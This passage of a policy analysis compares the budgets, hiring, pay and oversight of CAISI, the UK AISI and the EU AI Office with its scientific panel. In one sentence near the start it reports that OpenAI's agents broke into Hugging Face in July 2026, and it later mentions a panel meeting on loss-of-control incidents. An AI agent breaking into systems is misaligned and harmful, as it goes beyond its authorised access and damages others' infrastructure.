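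IFP's $84 million estimate is almost the same as AISI's budget, but this is weak evidence that both figures are about right, because IFP checked its staffing estimates against AISI's. The estimate also predates July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and containing agents became a more urgent part of testing.

The companies' safety documents show some of the gap's effect. Transformer found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have found flaws that the companies didn't credit to it or that the government kept secret. But a team of a few dozen people with seventeen tasks cannot spend as long on each model as AISI can.

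### Staff, pay and hiring

NIST gives no headcount in CAISI's mandate or in its recruitment notice. Transformer reported that AISI had more than three times as many staff as CAISI. That would put CAISI below 67 people based on AISI's stated total of about 200 in June 2026, or below 84 based on AISI's earlier total of around 250. The budget suggests the actual number is lower than either limit. CAISI probably employs a few dozen people, with others on loan or working as guests.

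The General Schedule sets pay for most federal office jobs. Its highest grade, GS-15, paid up to $195,200 in Washington in 2025. This is almost exactly AISI's maximum for staff below the senior leadership, so a researcher who leaves a frontier developer takes about the same pay cut at CAISI or AISI.

Pay ceilings therefore do little to explain why AISI is so much larger than CAISI. AISI can afford more posts, and it can offer its maximum pay through an allowance designed for AI specialists. An American manager needs an exception to pay more than $195,200. IFP thinks CAISI would need exceptions for senior researchers and team leaders. To make them, NIST can either create senior scientific posts above the ordinary grades or hire through the "excepted service", which is exempt from the government's standard competitive procedure.

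In December 2025 CAISI was recruiting software engineers, AI researchers, cyber and biosecurity specialists, biologists and measurement experts. It has offices in Washington and downtown San Francisco, according to NIST. Engineers at OpenAI or Anthropic can join the San Francisco office without moving, but the city's living costs are high relative to a federal salary.

The same notice offers three ways to work with CAISI: a federal job, a guest researcher arrangement or a collaboration through a non-profit organisation. In January 2025, NIST had about 3,400 employees and about 3,500 guest researchers, students and postdoctoral researchers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Government AI Hub With Bipartisan Backers Braces for Trump*. Guest researchers can help a centre with a small payroll do more, but outsiders then need to know who pays each guest, and NIST does not say so in its notice.

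CAISI can also borrow staff. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act allows universities, some non-profits and other levels of government to lend people to federal agencies, and agencies can lend people to each other without charge. Another agency can also pay CAISI to carry out an evaluation. IFP calls such measures piecemeal and doubts they could support even its $26 million version of the centre.

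### The 2025 cuts and the case for tours of duty

NIST lost staff in 2025 as the new administration cut the federal workforce. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site that compiles information from elsewhere, puts the layoffs at 73 people, about 2% of NIST's employees, but this figure is uncertain. The site does not specify how many of the 73 worked on AI safety, so the figure does not show how much capacity CAISI lost.

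NIST, the institute that houses CAISI, was also short of permanent managers. Slides from June 2025 (NIST, 2025) listed an acting chief financial officer, an acting chief counsel and acting heads of the communications laboratory and the standards office. A small centre relies on its parent institute for budgets, contracts and legal advice, so vacancies at the parent can slow the centre's hiring even when the centre's own posts are safe.

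More people left in 2026, though AP did not give a number. CAISI has also lost two directors since April, and by November the head of NIST was its acting director.

At a House of Representatives hearing in July 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources". He was speaking to Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman behind a bill to strengthen CAISI. According to FedScoop, Kratsios said that government finds it hard to recruit in general, and harder still when candidates can easily earn more by testing models for companies. He wanted CAISI to attract talented people for tours of duty, which he said would take money.

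Kratsios was describing much the same deal that AISI offers, and it has the same drawback that experienced testers keep leaving. CAISI also has a problem that a bigger budget would not solve, which is that candidates have to believe the job will still exist in two years. The White House removed a CAISI director in April after four days, partly because it disliked his former employer, Anthropic, according to Transformer. Other people at frontier developers may have concluded that their employment history could count against them.

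The federal government has hired engineers quickly elsewhere. The White House claimed in November 2026 that its US Tech Force programme had recruited nearly 500 people from the private sector in less than a year, MeriTalk reported. The White House had also lifted hiring limits at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which had added more than 200 people and expected to hire over 400 more. But CISA was partly replacing staff it had lost under the same administration, and most software engineers cannot do frontier AI research. Still, the government has shown that it can ease its hiring rules when it treats a job as urgent.

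### The halt to published reports

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out any compulsory licence, according to Mondaq's *AI: The Washington Report* (2026). The order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to create secret tests of models' cyber abilities, although CAISI was already testing those abilities.

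A week later the Wall Street Journal reported that officials, including national cyber director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the order (also published in the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). CAISI kept testing models and briefing other agencies, but people familiar with the matter said the loss of its public work had put its future in doubt. Some officials thought Cairncross was trying to gain control of model testing by giving CAISI's work to a new group.

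Secrecy has a reasonable purpose in this field, since a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help an attacker do the same. AISI also shares some findings only with certain agencies and companies. But it decides case by case what to withhold and still publishes a good deal, whereas the order to CAISI covered all its model assessments.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican like the president, criticized the halt in a letter asking Cairncross and Kratsios to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's involvement and wanted it to work with CAISI. He argued mainly that published tests help other researchers and American companies, and he pointed to CAISI's reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. By August other members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped, according to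 AP.

At least one later assessment became public. By November, NIST was listing CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, after the halt had begun. The assessment's title still used the name CAISI, which suggests that it was published before the renaming in the autumn. Officials may have relaxed the halt or made an exception for Chinese models. Such an exception would let the public see CAISI's assessments of Chinese models but not of the American models that most people in the United States use.

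The halt may also make recruitment harder. Researchers build their reputations by publishing, and AISI recruits partly by offering the chance to publish. CAISI offers similar salaries, so a candidate choosing between the two would now have a reason to prefer AISI.

### A new name and new managers

Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. NIST uses the term for its general page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), last updated on 30 September. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence around the same time.

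The new name did not change the centre's job. In its June 2025 slides, NIST had described CAISI as industry's main contact in government for testing and research on "commercial AI systems". The current mandate uses the same description, with "SI" in place of "AI".

Changes in who directs the work matter more. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The other leaders he named come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees federal hiring. None comes from the Commerce Department, which CAISI is part of.

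Eight days later, the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Reuters was citing The Information, a technology news site, which relied on unnamed officials. One of those officials said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross six months earlier to help manage CAISI. If so, Cairncross already had a role in running CAISI when he told it to stop publishing.

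The two former officials who told AP in November about informal reporting to a White House office may have meant the same plan or a more limited version of it. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, and neither makes clear whether the White House can change CAISI's findings or only sees them first.

The critics who fear officials might alter findings to suit technology companies also told AP that the arrangement could politicise decisions on subjects as serious as biological weapons. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research organisation, objected that the wider emphasis on national security favoured secrecy and neglected consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would shape policy.

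Others think the move could help CAISI. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department showed that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to the people making decisions on AI. Supporters of the change told AP that it could make CAISI more prominent and perhaps better funded. They have a point, because CAISI had little influence before the move. Transformer reported that it played only a marginal part in the administration's decisions to restrict Anthropic's Mythos and Fable and to delay OpenAI's GPT-5.6, although it appears to have tested Anthropic's model days before the company took it offline.

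AISI also moved to the centre of government in 2026, and its findings now reach the prime minister directly. Working close to political leaders therefore need not stop a testing body from speaking publicly. But AISI continued to publish after its move, while CAISI was already saying much less in public before its officials began reporting to the White House. This makes the fear of politicisation seem better founded, although no one has publicly identified a finding that the White House altered. The more hopeful reading would be much easier to believe if CAISI resumed publishing assessments of American models, including ones that embarrassed their makers.

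### OpenAI's support for the body that tests it

In early June 2026, OpenAI published a policy blueprint calling for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities. The company's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told reporters that CAISI could carry out sophisticated testing and had good relationships with leading companies. The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was among the companies that had talked to administration officials about preserving CAISI's power.

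Companies rarely ask for a better-funded examiner, but OpenAI had practical reasons to do so. It already knew CAISI, which has no power to stop a release and employs people who understand OpenAI's models. Security agencies might be slower and harder to deal with, and analysts told the Journal that companies could face delays if national security officials judged a model risky. A respected federal tester could also strengthen the industry's case against separate rules in each state.

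OpenAI's support for a larger CAISI budget fits George Stigler's observation that industries often want regulation on terms that suit them, but it is not evidence that OpenAI controls CAISI. Congress would provide the money and set the amount, and OpenAI would have no formal say in how CAISI spent it. People with quite different interests also support a larger budget. Democrats and Republicans in Congress want one, and *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), published in the free-market Manhattan Institute's City Journal, argues for one. A better-funded CAISI could also test OpenAI's models more thoroughly and rely less on the company's explanations.

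OpenAI's support suggests that it does not see CAISI as a serious threat to its business. That may be because CAISI is professional and fair, or because it has no powers. OpenAI's attitude would be more revealing if Congress proposed giving CAISI the power to demand access to models or block their release.

Direct funding from industry would be harder to defend. The EPIC Act, a separate bill that IFP supports, would create a non-profit foundation through which companies and philanthropies could support parts of NIST, including CAISI. The foundation could pay for fellowships and research partnerships that are hard to fund through ordinary federal budgets. But a developer that paid for a fellowship would help supply the people who test its products, and CAISI could come to depend on that developer's continued support.

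### The bill in Congress

The executive branch set up CAISI under President Biden, and Congress has never formally authorised it, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* noted. A commerce secretary could therefore reorganise it again or close it.

Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year. The House Science Committee approved it unanimously on 25 June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation sets the amount that Congress may provide, but the money itself requires a separate spending law.

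Obernolte himself thinks $20 million is too little. He told Kratsios in July that CAISI would eventually need "closer to $100 million a year". He and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had already proposed $100 million for each fiscal year from 2027 to 2029 in the Great American AI Act, a much longer draft that they released in early June. A budget of that size would be slightly larger than AISI's current one.

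Transformer attributed the lower figure to a House rule that bills may not authorise more than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee. The ceiling for CAISI was $20 million, so members could not formally propose more. FedScoop reported instead that Obernolte offered an amendment for $100 million and withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, said she would have supported the increase.

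The administration had already requested $27 million for CAISI in the president's fiscal 2027 budget, more than the bill would allow. The request combined a base of $11 million with $16 million for testing frontier models quickly, evaluating Chinese ones and following AI progress at home and abroad. IFP pointed out that officials prepared it before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, so it did not reflect the new concern about cyber-attacks.

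At $20 million, CAISI would have about a quarter of AISI's annual budget. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that CAISI could continue roughly what it was doing, "maybe a little bit better". The legal footing might help recruitment more than the money, because it would give candidates some assurance that the centre would survive a change of minister or president. The bill also calls for a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and whether it needs more powers, but it would not require developers to submit their models for testing.

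The bill has not become law. As of September 2026, none of the AI bills that the Science Committee approved over the summer had reached the full House, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte hoped to combine them with other parts of the Great American AI Act for a vote in December. That could speed up H.R. 9363, but it would also tie CAISI's funding to a dispute over the draft's plan to override state laws on AI development for three years, which most Democrats oppose in its present form. If the bill does not pass both chambers before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

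## EU AI Office: recruiting under EU staff rules

The AI Office can order a developer to hand over documents or open a model to testing, while AISI and CAISI can only ask. But it hires staff for this work under the EU institutions' employment rules, which impose fixed pay grades, a standard entrance test and a nationality requirement. In July 2026, shortly before its enforcement powers began, the office advertised about 40 new jobs. The conditions attached to those jobs largely explain why the office grows slowly.

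### The July 2026 call

The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertised 40 posts for contract agents, whom EU institutions hire on fixed pay grades for a limited number of years. The posts were for technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals. Most recruits would join unit A.2, which handles regulation and compliance, or unit A.3, which handles the safety of the most advanced models. The Commission did not say how many posts were for each kind of job, so outsiders cannot tell how many will go to people able to test a model.

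The technology specialists would build and run tests, and work with lawyers on possible breaches of the AI Act. The Commission listed ten kinds of expertise it wanted, including training large models, attacking their safeguards, protecting their weights and forecasting their progress. It set no minimum experience for these jobs, whereas legal officers need at least two years. A recent graduate could therefore apply, as could someone leaving a frontier developer.

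Every applicant must be a citizen of an EU country, which shuts out American, British, Chinese and Indian researchers. Xander Davies, the American who leads AISI's red team, could not have applied to do the same work in Brussels. EU citizens who live in London or San Francisco still qualify, but there may not be many. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European technology think tank, told Transformer that the pool of AI specialists with European nationality was very small, and that those in demand often moved to the United States for the pay.

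An unwritten preference for a balance of nationalities may narrow the field further. András Baneth, a consultant who advises on EU staffing, doubted that any fixed rule required balance among the 27 nationalities, but thought there was an implicit political wish for it. If he is right, a well-qualified candidate from a country already well represented in the office could be at a disadvantage.

Applicants also need a thorough knowledge of one official EU language and a satisfactory knowledge of a second. This probably excludes few researchers from continental Europe, because most already work in English and grew up speaking another language. It is a bigger obstacle for an Irish engineer who speaks only English, or for an EU citizen who grew up in the United States.

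The recruitment process also includes CAST, a computer-based multiple-choice exam run by the European Personnel Selection Office, which recruits for the EU institutions. People can apply before taking it by registering in the selection office's database and filling in a separate form for the AI Office. When a post becomes vacant, officials search the forms for the best matches and may invite those people to sit the test, attend an interview or both. Passing the test does not guarantee an offer. AISI also tests its technical applicants, but with exercises drawn from the job, such as coding.

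CAST may exclude few strong candidates outright, but it adds a stage to an already slow hiring process. Transformer found in 2025 that hiring took several months, and Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute said some candidates had accepted other jobs while they waited.

Successful applicants get a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to a maximum of six years in total. Someone at a frontier developer would have to give up unvested shares, and perhaps move a family to Brussels, for a job guaranteed for only twelve months. The six-year limit is less of a deterrent, since AISI's staff often think of their jobs as temporary. But the Commission's cases against large technology companies can last for years, so the limit may force some of the people who open a case against a developer to leave before it ends.

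The jobs are also subject to conflict-of-interest rules, but the Commission did not specify in the advertisement what those rules require of an applicant who owns shares in an AI developer.

The jobs may never become available, because they depend on the EU's 2027 budget and its long-term budget for 2028 to 2034, and the Commission reserved the right to postpone or stop the recruitment. Applications closed on 8 September 2026 for posts that would become available during 2027. Someone who applied on the last day would wait about four months for a January start, or about fifteen for a December start. People with other offers are the least likely to wait that long.

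### Pay and tax

The Commission advertised the jobs by pay group and did not list salaries. Technology specialists, lawyers and operations staff would join Function Group IV, the graduate-level group, which covers grades 13 to 18. Paralegals would join Function Group III, which covers grades 8 to 12. Education and experience determine the starting grade.

In 2025 Transformer reported that the office's recent job advertisements offered salaries of $55,000 to $120,000. EU staff pay income tax on their salaries to the EU, not to the country where they live, and Transformer described their tax obligations as minimal.

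Before tax, the top of that range is about three-fifths of the maximum at AISI and CAISI, roughly $195,000 at each. After tax, the gap with AISI is much smaller. British income tax and national insurance take almost 40% of a £145,000 salary, leaving about £89,000 ($118,000) before pension contributions. An AI Office employee who pays little tax on $120,000 would not take home much less. The difference in pay should therefore matter less to a specialist choosing between Brussels and London than the advertised salaries suggest.

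The pay difference between the two public bodies is small compared with the gap between either of them and companies. Someone who left a $1 million package for the AI Office's top salary would earn about an eighth as much. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament (MEP) who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that these would be good salaries in almost any other sector but did not compete with what AI specialists could earn. Baneth added that the rigid pay scales leave managers little room to improve an offer. AISI faces a similar gap, but it can vary its technical allowance.

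### How many people work there

Published figures for the AI Office's size differ partly because they measure different things. The European Commission says the whole office has six units and two advisers. Some of its staff work on innovation or international cooperation, while units A.2 and A.3 enforce the AI Act. A.3, the safety unit, oversees the most capable models.

The earliest count in the table comes from *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024), by Axel Voss, a German MEP who helped negotiate the AI Act. The June 2026 figures come from a parliamentary reply by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for the office, which Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The other figures come from journalists: Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*; Stan's (2026) *EU AI Act enforcement starts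 Sunday with a 36-person team*; tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article based on Politico's reporting; and Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, from Sweden.

| Date | Source | Whole office | Units A.2 and A.3 | Safety unit (A.3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Voss | around 85 | not given | not given |
| September 2025 | Transformer | more than 125 | not given | not given |
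| June 2026 | Pisonero Hernández | more than 140 | not given | over 40 |
| July 2026 | Politis | not given | 71 | not given |
| July 2026 | Stan | not given | not given | 36 |
| July 2026 | tportal | not given | not given | 37 |
| August 2026 | Dagens PS | about 145 | not given | about 35 |

Virkkunen's figure for the safety unit is a little higher than the journalists'. Several people may have left between June and July, or she may have included trainees or experts on loan. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) noted that in September the New York Times also put the unit at about 40. Whichever figure is right, the unit is probably no bigger than CAISI, and AISI has at least twice as many technical staff as the unit has staff in total. Virkkunen said most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

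When enforcement began, AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described a new team and an expansion of the office by 38 people. AP may have been describing either the existing safety unit or the jobs planned for 2027, since both numbers are close to 38. The 38 people are unlikely to be an additional group.

The office as a whole grew by about 60 people between December 2024 and August 2026, but only about 20 of them arrived in the last year of that period.

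It is hard to tell whether this growth met the Commission's targets, because they are unclear. On an earlier version of its page about the office, the Commission promised more than 140 staff, a number the office had reached by June 2026. In September 2025, Transformer reported that the office had more than 125 people and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, which would have brought the total to about 160. The office was still short of that in August 2026.

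A third target is higher but may be a mistake. In *Answer for question E-001868/25*, Virkkunen (2025) told Parliament in June 2025 that two recruitment calls were meant to bring the number of full-time posts to 202 by the end of the year. This number comes from a copy on the German document service Polit-X. The copy runs footnote numbers into the text, turning "2025" into "20253", so the 202 could be a similar error, although the footnotes around it appear to be in order without it. If the number is correct and refers to the whole office, the office was still nearly 60 people short eight months after the deadline.

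The plans changed again in November 2025, when the Commission proposed giving the office more enforcement work. According to *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025), it wanted another 53 people for this and to run a regulatory sandbox, where companies can try out AI systems under supervision. The 40 or so jobs advertised in July may be part of those 53, in which case the office was given the new duties well before it had the staff to carry them out.

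### The empty senior posts

In 2024 the MEPs Van Sparrentak, Hahn and Voss asked the Commission to choose a director with an international reputation and a deep understanding of AI (*Selection procedure for and profile of the director*). The office then spent much of its first two years without the two people who were supposed to lead its technical work.

The safety unit had no permanent head from June 2024 until December 2025, when the Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office*). Lucilla Sioli, the head of the AI Office, also ran the unit during those eighteen months. In that time the office published the code of practice that companies can follow to comply with the AI Act, and the Act's rules on general-purpose models took effect.

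Delescluse is a long-serving EU official who had worked on telecoms policy, mobile roaming charges and the distribution of EU technology funding. He has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety, according to tportal. This inexperience need not be a serious weakness in a manager who must get legal decisions through the Commission. AISI has also had directors from government, but it paired them with scientists such as Geoffrey Irving. The AI Office could not do this because it had no lead scientific adviser.

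The Commission first looked for an adviser inside the EU institutions, found nobody suitable and opened the search to outsiders, according to MLex's *EU search for AI Office's lead scientific adviser opened up*. The Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent not familiar faces* criticised the internal search, arguing that the institutions were very unlikely to employ a highly qualified AI scientist already. The think tank pointed out that Britain and the United States had hired former DeepMind and OpenAI researchers.

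Applications for the AI Office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024. Kroet (2025) reported in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI* that the post was still empty the following May, despite "dozens of applications". The Commission may not have found any of the applicants good enough, or its first choices may have turned it down. It named Alessandro Abate, a professor at Oxford, in the summer of 2026, about nineteen months after the deadline and just as enforcement was starting.

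Abate studies how to check that partly random systems, including autonomous ones, meet their designers' specifications. He will support the office's scientific assessment of general-purpose models and its work on testing, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. By appointing a professor, the Commission gained scientific standing without recruiting from a company it regulates. But the office still needs to know how those companies train and test their models in practice, and that knowledge will have to come mainly from the staff below him.

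### Staff from industry and from AISI

The Commission does not publish the names of most people who will investigate AI companies, because it normally keeps junior officials' names private. Transformer reported that the Commission recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, but only a few members of the safety unit are publicly known.

The first person to join the unit, Jan Brauner, was a researcher at Oxford and at RAND, an American research organisation. Simon Möller came from Google in Zurich. Wout Schellaert, who tested the safety of OpenAI's models as a contractor in 2023, joined the Commission in early 2025 and has since left.

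On this evidence, the AI Office has recruited fewer people from frontier developers than AISI has. It may therefore face less risk of staff favouring their former employers, but it is also more likely to need a company's help to understand what that company has handed over. The sample is too small to support further conclusions.

The UK AISI competes with the AI Office for the same people, and staff have moved in both directions. The citizenship rule gives AISI an advantage, because the AI Office can hire only those AISI employees who are EU citizens.

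Location probably favours London too. Pal told Transformer that European specialists who stay in Europe tend to choose cities with an established AI industry, such as London, Paris or Amsterdam, over Brussels, where all the AI Office's advertised jobs are. AISI also started with £100 million (about $135 million), compared with €46.5 million (about $55 million) for the AI Office, according to Centre for Future Generations figures that Transformer quoted.

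Pay explains why both bodies struggle to attract people from OpenAI or Google, but it explains less of the difference between them, because British tax takes a large share of AISI's salaries. Nationality, speed and location better explain AISI's faster growth. But these factors, like pay, affect how hard it is to fill existing jobs. The AI Office has also had fewer jobs to fill, and the Commission and the governments and MEPs who agree its budget decide how many there are. Voss noted in 2024 that Virkkunen had promised 200 people by the end of 2025 to enforce the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and those jobs came under the same staff rules.

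### How many people the office needs

Voss wanted a similar number for AI. In December 2024 he called for more than 200 people in units A.2 and A.3 by the end of 2025, most of them to oversee the most advanced models. By his count, only about 30 of the office's staff were then working specifically on the AI Act, although the Commission had promised a year earlier to add 80 people for the job. He complained that the new recruits seemed to be spread across the office's other tasks. In July 2026 the two units had 71 people. If the Commission fills all 40 new posts and nobody leaves, the units will have about 111 people at the end of 2027, little more than half the number Voss wanted by the end of 2025.

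Pour Demain, an AI policy think tank, has called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Christoph. *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), an article on the Czech business site AI Founders, reports that eight think tanks made the same request in an open letter, with the safety unit's 36 people as the starting point. To grow from 36 to 160 in four years, the unit would have to add about 30 people a year, whereas the whole office recently added about 20 in a year.

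The two demands are closer than they look, because Voss also counted the compliance unit. Supporters of both can point to the office's growing workload. Under the changes the Commission proposed in 2025, the office also supervises AI systems that run on their maker's own model, such as a company's chatbot, and systems that form part of very large online platforms.

The Commission has not accepted either number. After Anthropic disclosed what its Mythos model could do, Piotr Müller, a Polish MEP, asked how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. Virkkunen answered with the figures of over 140 and over 40. She added that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also supported the Commission department that the office belongs to, including its cybersecurity unit, and that from August companies would have to answer requests for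 information, as Pisonero Hernández reported.

Her answer is reasonable up to a point, because the office does not have to do everything itself and can also draw on contractors and a scientific panel of 60 outside experts. But ENISA's specialists can help with hacking risks, but not with those from biological weapons or manipulation. Mandatory information requests, such as those the office sent in late August, also give its own staff more documents to read.

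A small staff can still achieve a lot if it chooses its cases well. Chloé Touzet of the AI risk group SaferAI argued that regulators should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, and not wait for a major incident. She expected the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). On this view, early enforcement matters at least as much as hiring more people.

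Some dangers may get no attention at all. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation, warned in Dagens PS against spending all the office's resources on cybersecurity and loss of control because those were in the headlines. AI Founders expected such a small team to act mainly on complaints, which would make it hard for the team to find problems known only inside a company.

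Voss was still dissatisfied in the autumn of 2026, after two months of enforcement. Although he belongs to the same party as Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, he said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, Uuk reported.

Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain thinks the Commission needs to change both how it employs people and how many it employs. He told Politico that it should offer competitive pay, secure contracts and direct communication channels, according to tportal. The July advertisement offered the usual pay grades and a one-year contract.

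## The EU scientific panel and contracted evaluators: expertise from outside the office

The AI Office can also use experts it does not employ. In June 2026 the European Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 outsiders to advise the office. Some months earlier, the Commission had started paying companies and non-profits to build tests for dangerous models. Both arrangements let the office use Americans and others whom EU staff rules exclude, but the safeguards differ. Panel members may not work for AI companies, whereas the Commission has awarded a contract to a consultancy that does business with Microsoft.

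### How the Commission chose the panel

The Commission took applications for the panel from 16 June to 14 September 2025 and announced the members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. More than 1,000 people applied, according to the University of Hamburg (2026), whose professor Judith Simon was selected. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) asked for a PhD or equivalent experience, a record of research on AI or its effects, and expertise in at least one of eight areas, such as testing models or measuring the computing used to train them.

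Nationality still matters for the panel, but less than it does for the office's own jobs. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least four-fifths of the members to come from the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, with no more than three from any one of those countries. On the European Commission's published list, 49 members come from these countries, and every EU country has at least one. The other 11, one fewer than the maximum, include two Americans, two Britons and two Canadians, one of whom is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The limit of three per country presumably kept out some strong French or German applicants.

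The list of members gives their nationalities, and a separate document gives their biographies and interests. According to the Commission, most members work in academia, and the rest work in organisations linked to the public sector, independent research or civil society. Three are at the University of Cambridge, including the chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems announced another three. Mantas Mazeika works for the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, which announced his appointment in *Research Scientist Mantas Mazeika Appointed to the EU AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026). Current employees of frontier developers were not eligible to join.

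Former employees of AI companies could join the panel. Two members, Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton, used to work at OpenAI and bring some of the inside knowledge that the office has had trouble hiring for.

### Independence, declarations and pay

Panel members serve two-year terms, which the Commission can renew. During a term, they may not be employed by any provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, whether a small firm or a frontier developer. The regulation also bars them from having any contract with a provider if the contract could affect their independence. The employment ban has no waiting period, so a researcher could apply the week after leaving a developer.

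Panel members may own shares in AI companies, provided they disclose them. The application form asked about current investments above a set value and about the previous five years of jobs, consulting, unpaid posts, advisory board seats and research funding, including funding for the applicant's institution. Members must also disclose relevant interests of their spouses, parents and children. The Commission publishes these declarations, so the public can learn more about a panel member's ties to industry than about an AISI researcher's.

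Research funding may be the hardest interest to judge. A professor whose laboratory receives money or free computing from a developer has a reason to stay on good terms with that developer, but the contract may be with the university rather than the professor. The regulation does not specify whether such a contract would disqualify the professor.

The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, run the panel's secretariat and handle conflicts of interest. The Commission also chooses which members work on each task, after consulting the chair. In November its list of members still included Alessandro Abate, whom it had also named as the office's lead scientific adviser. The independence rules don't forbid this, because they concern AI providers, but a member who also advises the office is poorly placed to criticise it.

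The Commission pays panel members only for work that the AI Office requests, and only if it appoints them as rapporteur (the member who leads the task) or contributor. It also covers travel. Neither the call nor the regulation gives a rate. Members can start work on their own initiative, but the regulation provides no pay for it, so an unrequested warning would apparently be unpaid.

### How an alert can start an investigation

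The panel's strongest power, under Article 90 of the AI Act, is to send the office a "qualified alert" about a possible systemic risk from a general-purpose model. At least half of the members plus one must vote for the alert, which means 31 votes if all 60 places are filled.

The office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers to demand documents, evaluate the model or require the company to act. If it needs more information from the panel, the two weeks start only when that information arrives. Before acting, the office must inform the board of member states' representatives, and three panel members then advise the Commission on the measures. The office can also close the alert and do nothing, so the panel can make it consider a risk quickly but cannot make it investigate.

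The regulation does not require the office to give reasons for closing an alert, but the office must give reasons when it refuses a panel request for a developer's documents. A rapporteur can make such a request with the support of a third of the panel's members. If the office agrees that the documents are necessary and that the request is proportionate and respects trade secrets, the Commission can demand them from the developer. Only the rapporteur and the contributors may read what the developer sends. Thirty-one members might therefore have to vote on an alert when at most three of them had seen the main evidence.

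On 9 October 2026, the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models. It also discussed the prospect of AI systems improving themselves and how well people can monitor models. The Commission's short notice of the meeting mentions no alert.

National authorities can also ask panel members for help with AI systems on the market, though these requests may take up little of their time at first. According to Marcelin, only eight of the 27 EU countries appeared on the Commission's list of national contact points by March 2026.

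### Independent experts who run evaluations

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. They can come from the panel or elsewhere, but all must meet the same standards of expertise and independence from providers. Before appointing a panel member, the Commission must check whether the evaluation would compromise any task that person is already doing for the panel. For instance, someone advising on whether a model poses a systemic risk might find it hard to stay impartial after testing it. In that case, the Commission would give the panel task to someone else.

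Panel members have other jobs, and a serious evaluation can take a team of engineers weeks. So the panel is probably more useful for planning tests and interpreting results than for running them. The Commission has turned to contractors for the engineering.

### The €9 million contracts

In spring 2025, the European Commission invited bids for the work described in its *Technical Assistance for AI Safety*. The tender was worth €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five of its six lots, or separate contracts, covered particular dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyber-attacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation; and sociotechnical risks, which arise from how people and institutions use AI. The sixth was for software and cloud computing to test AI agents.

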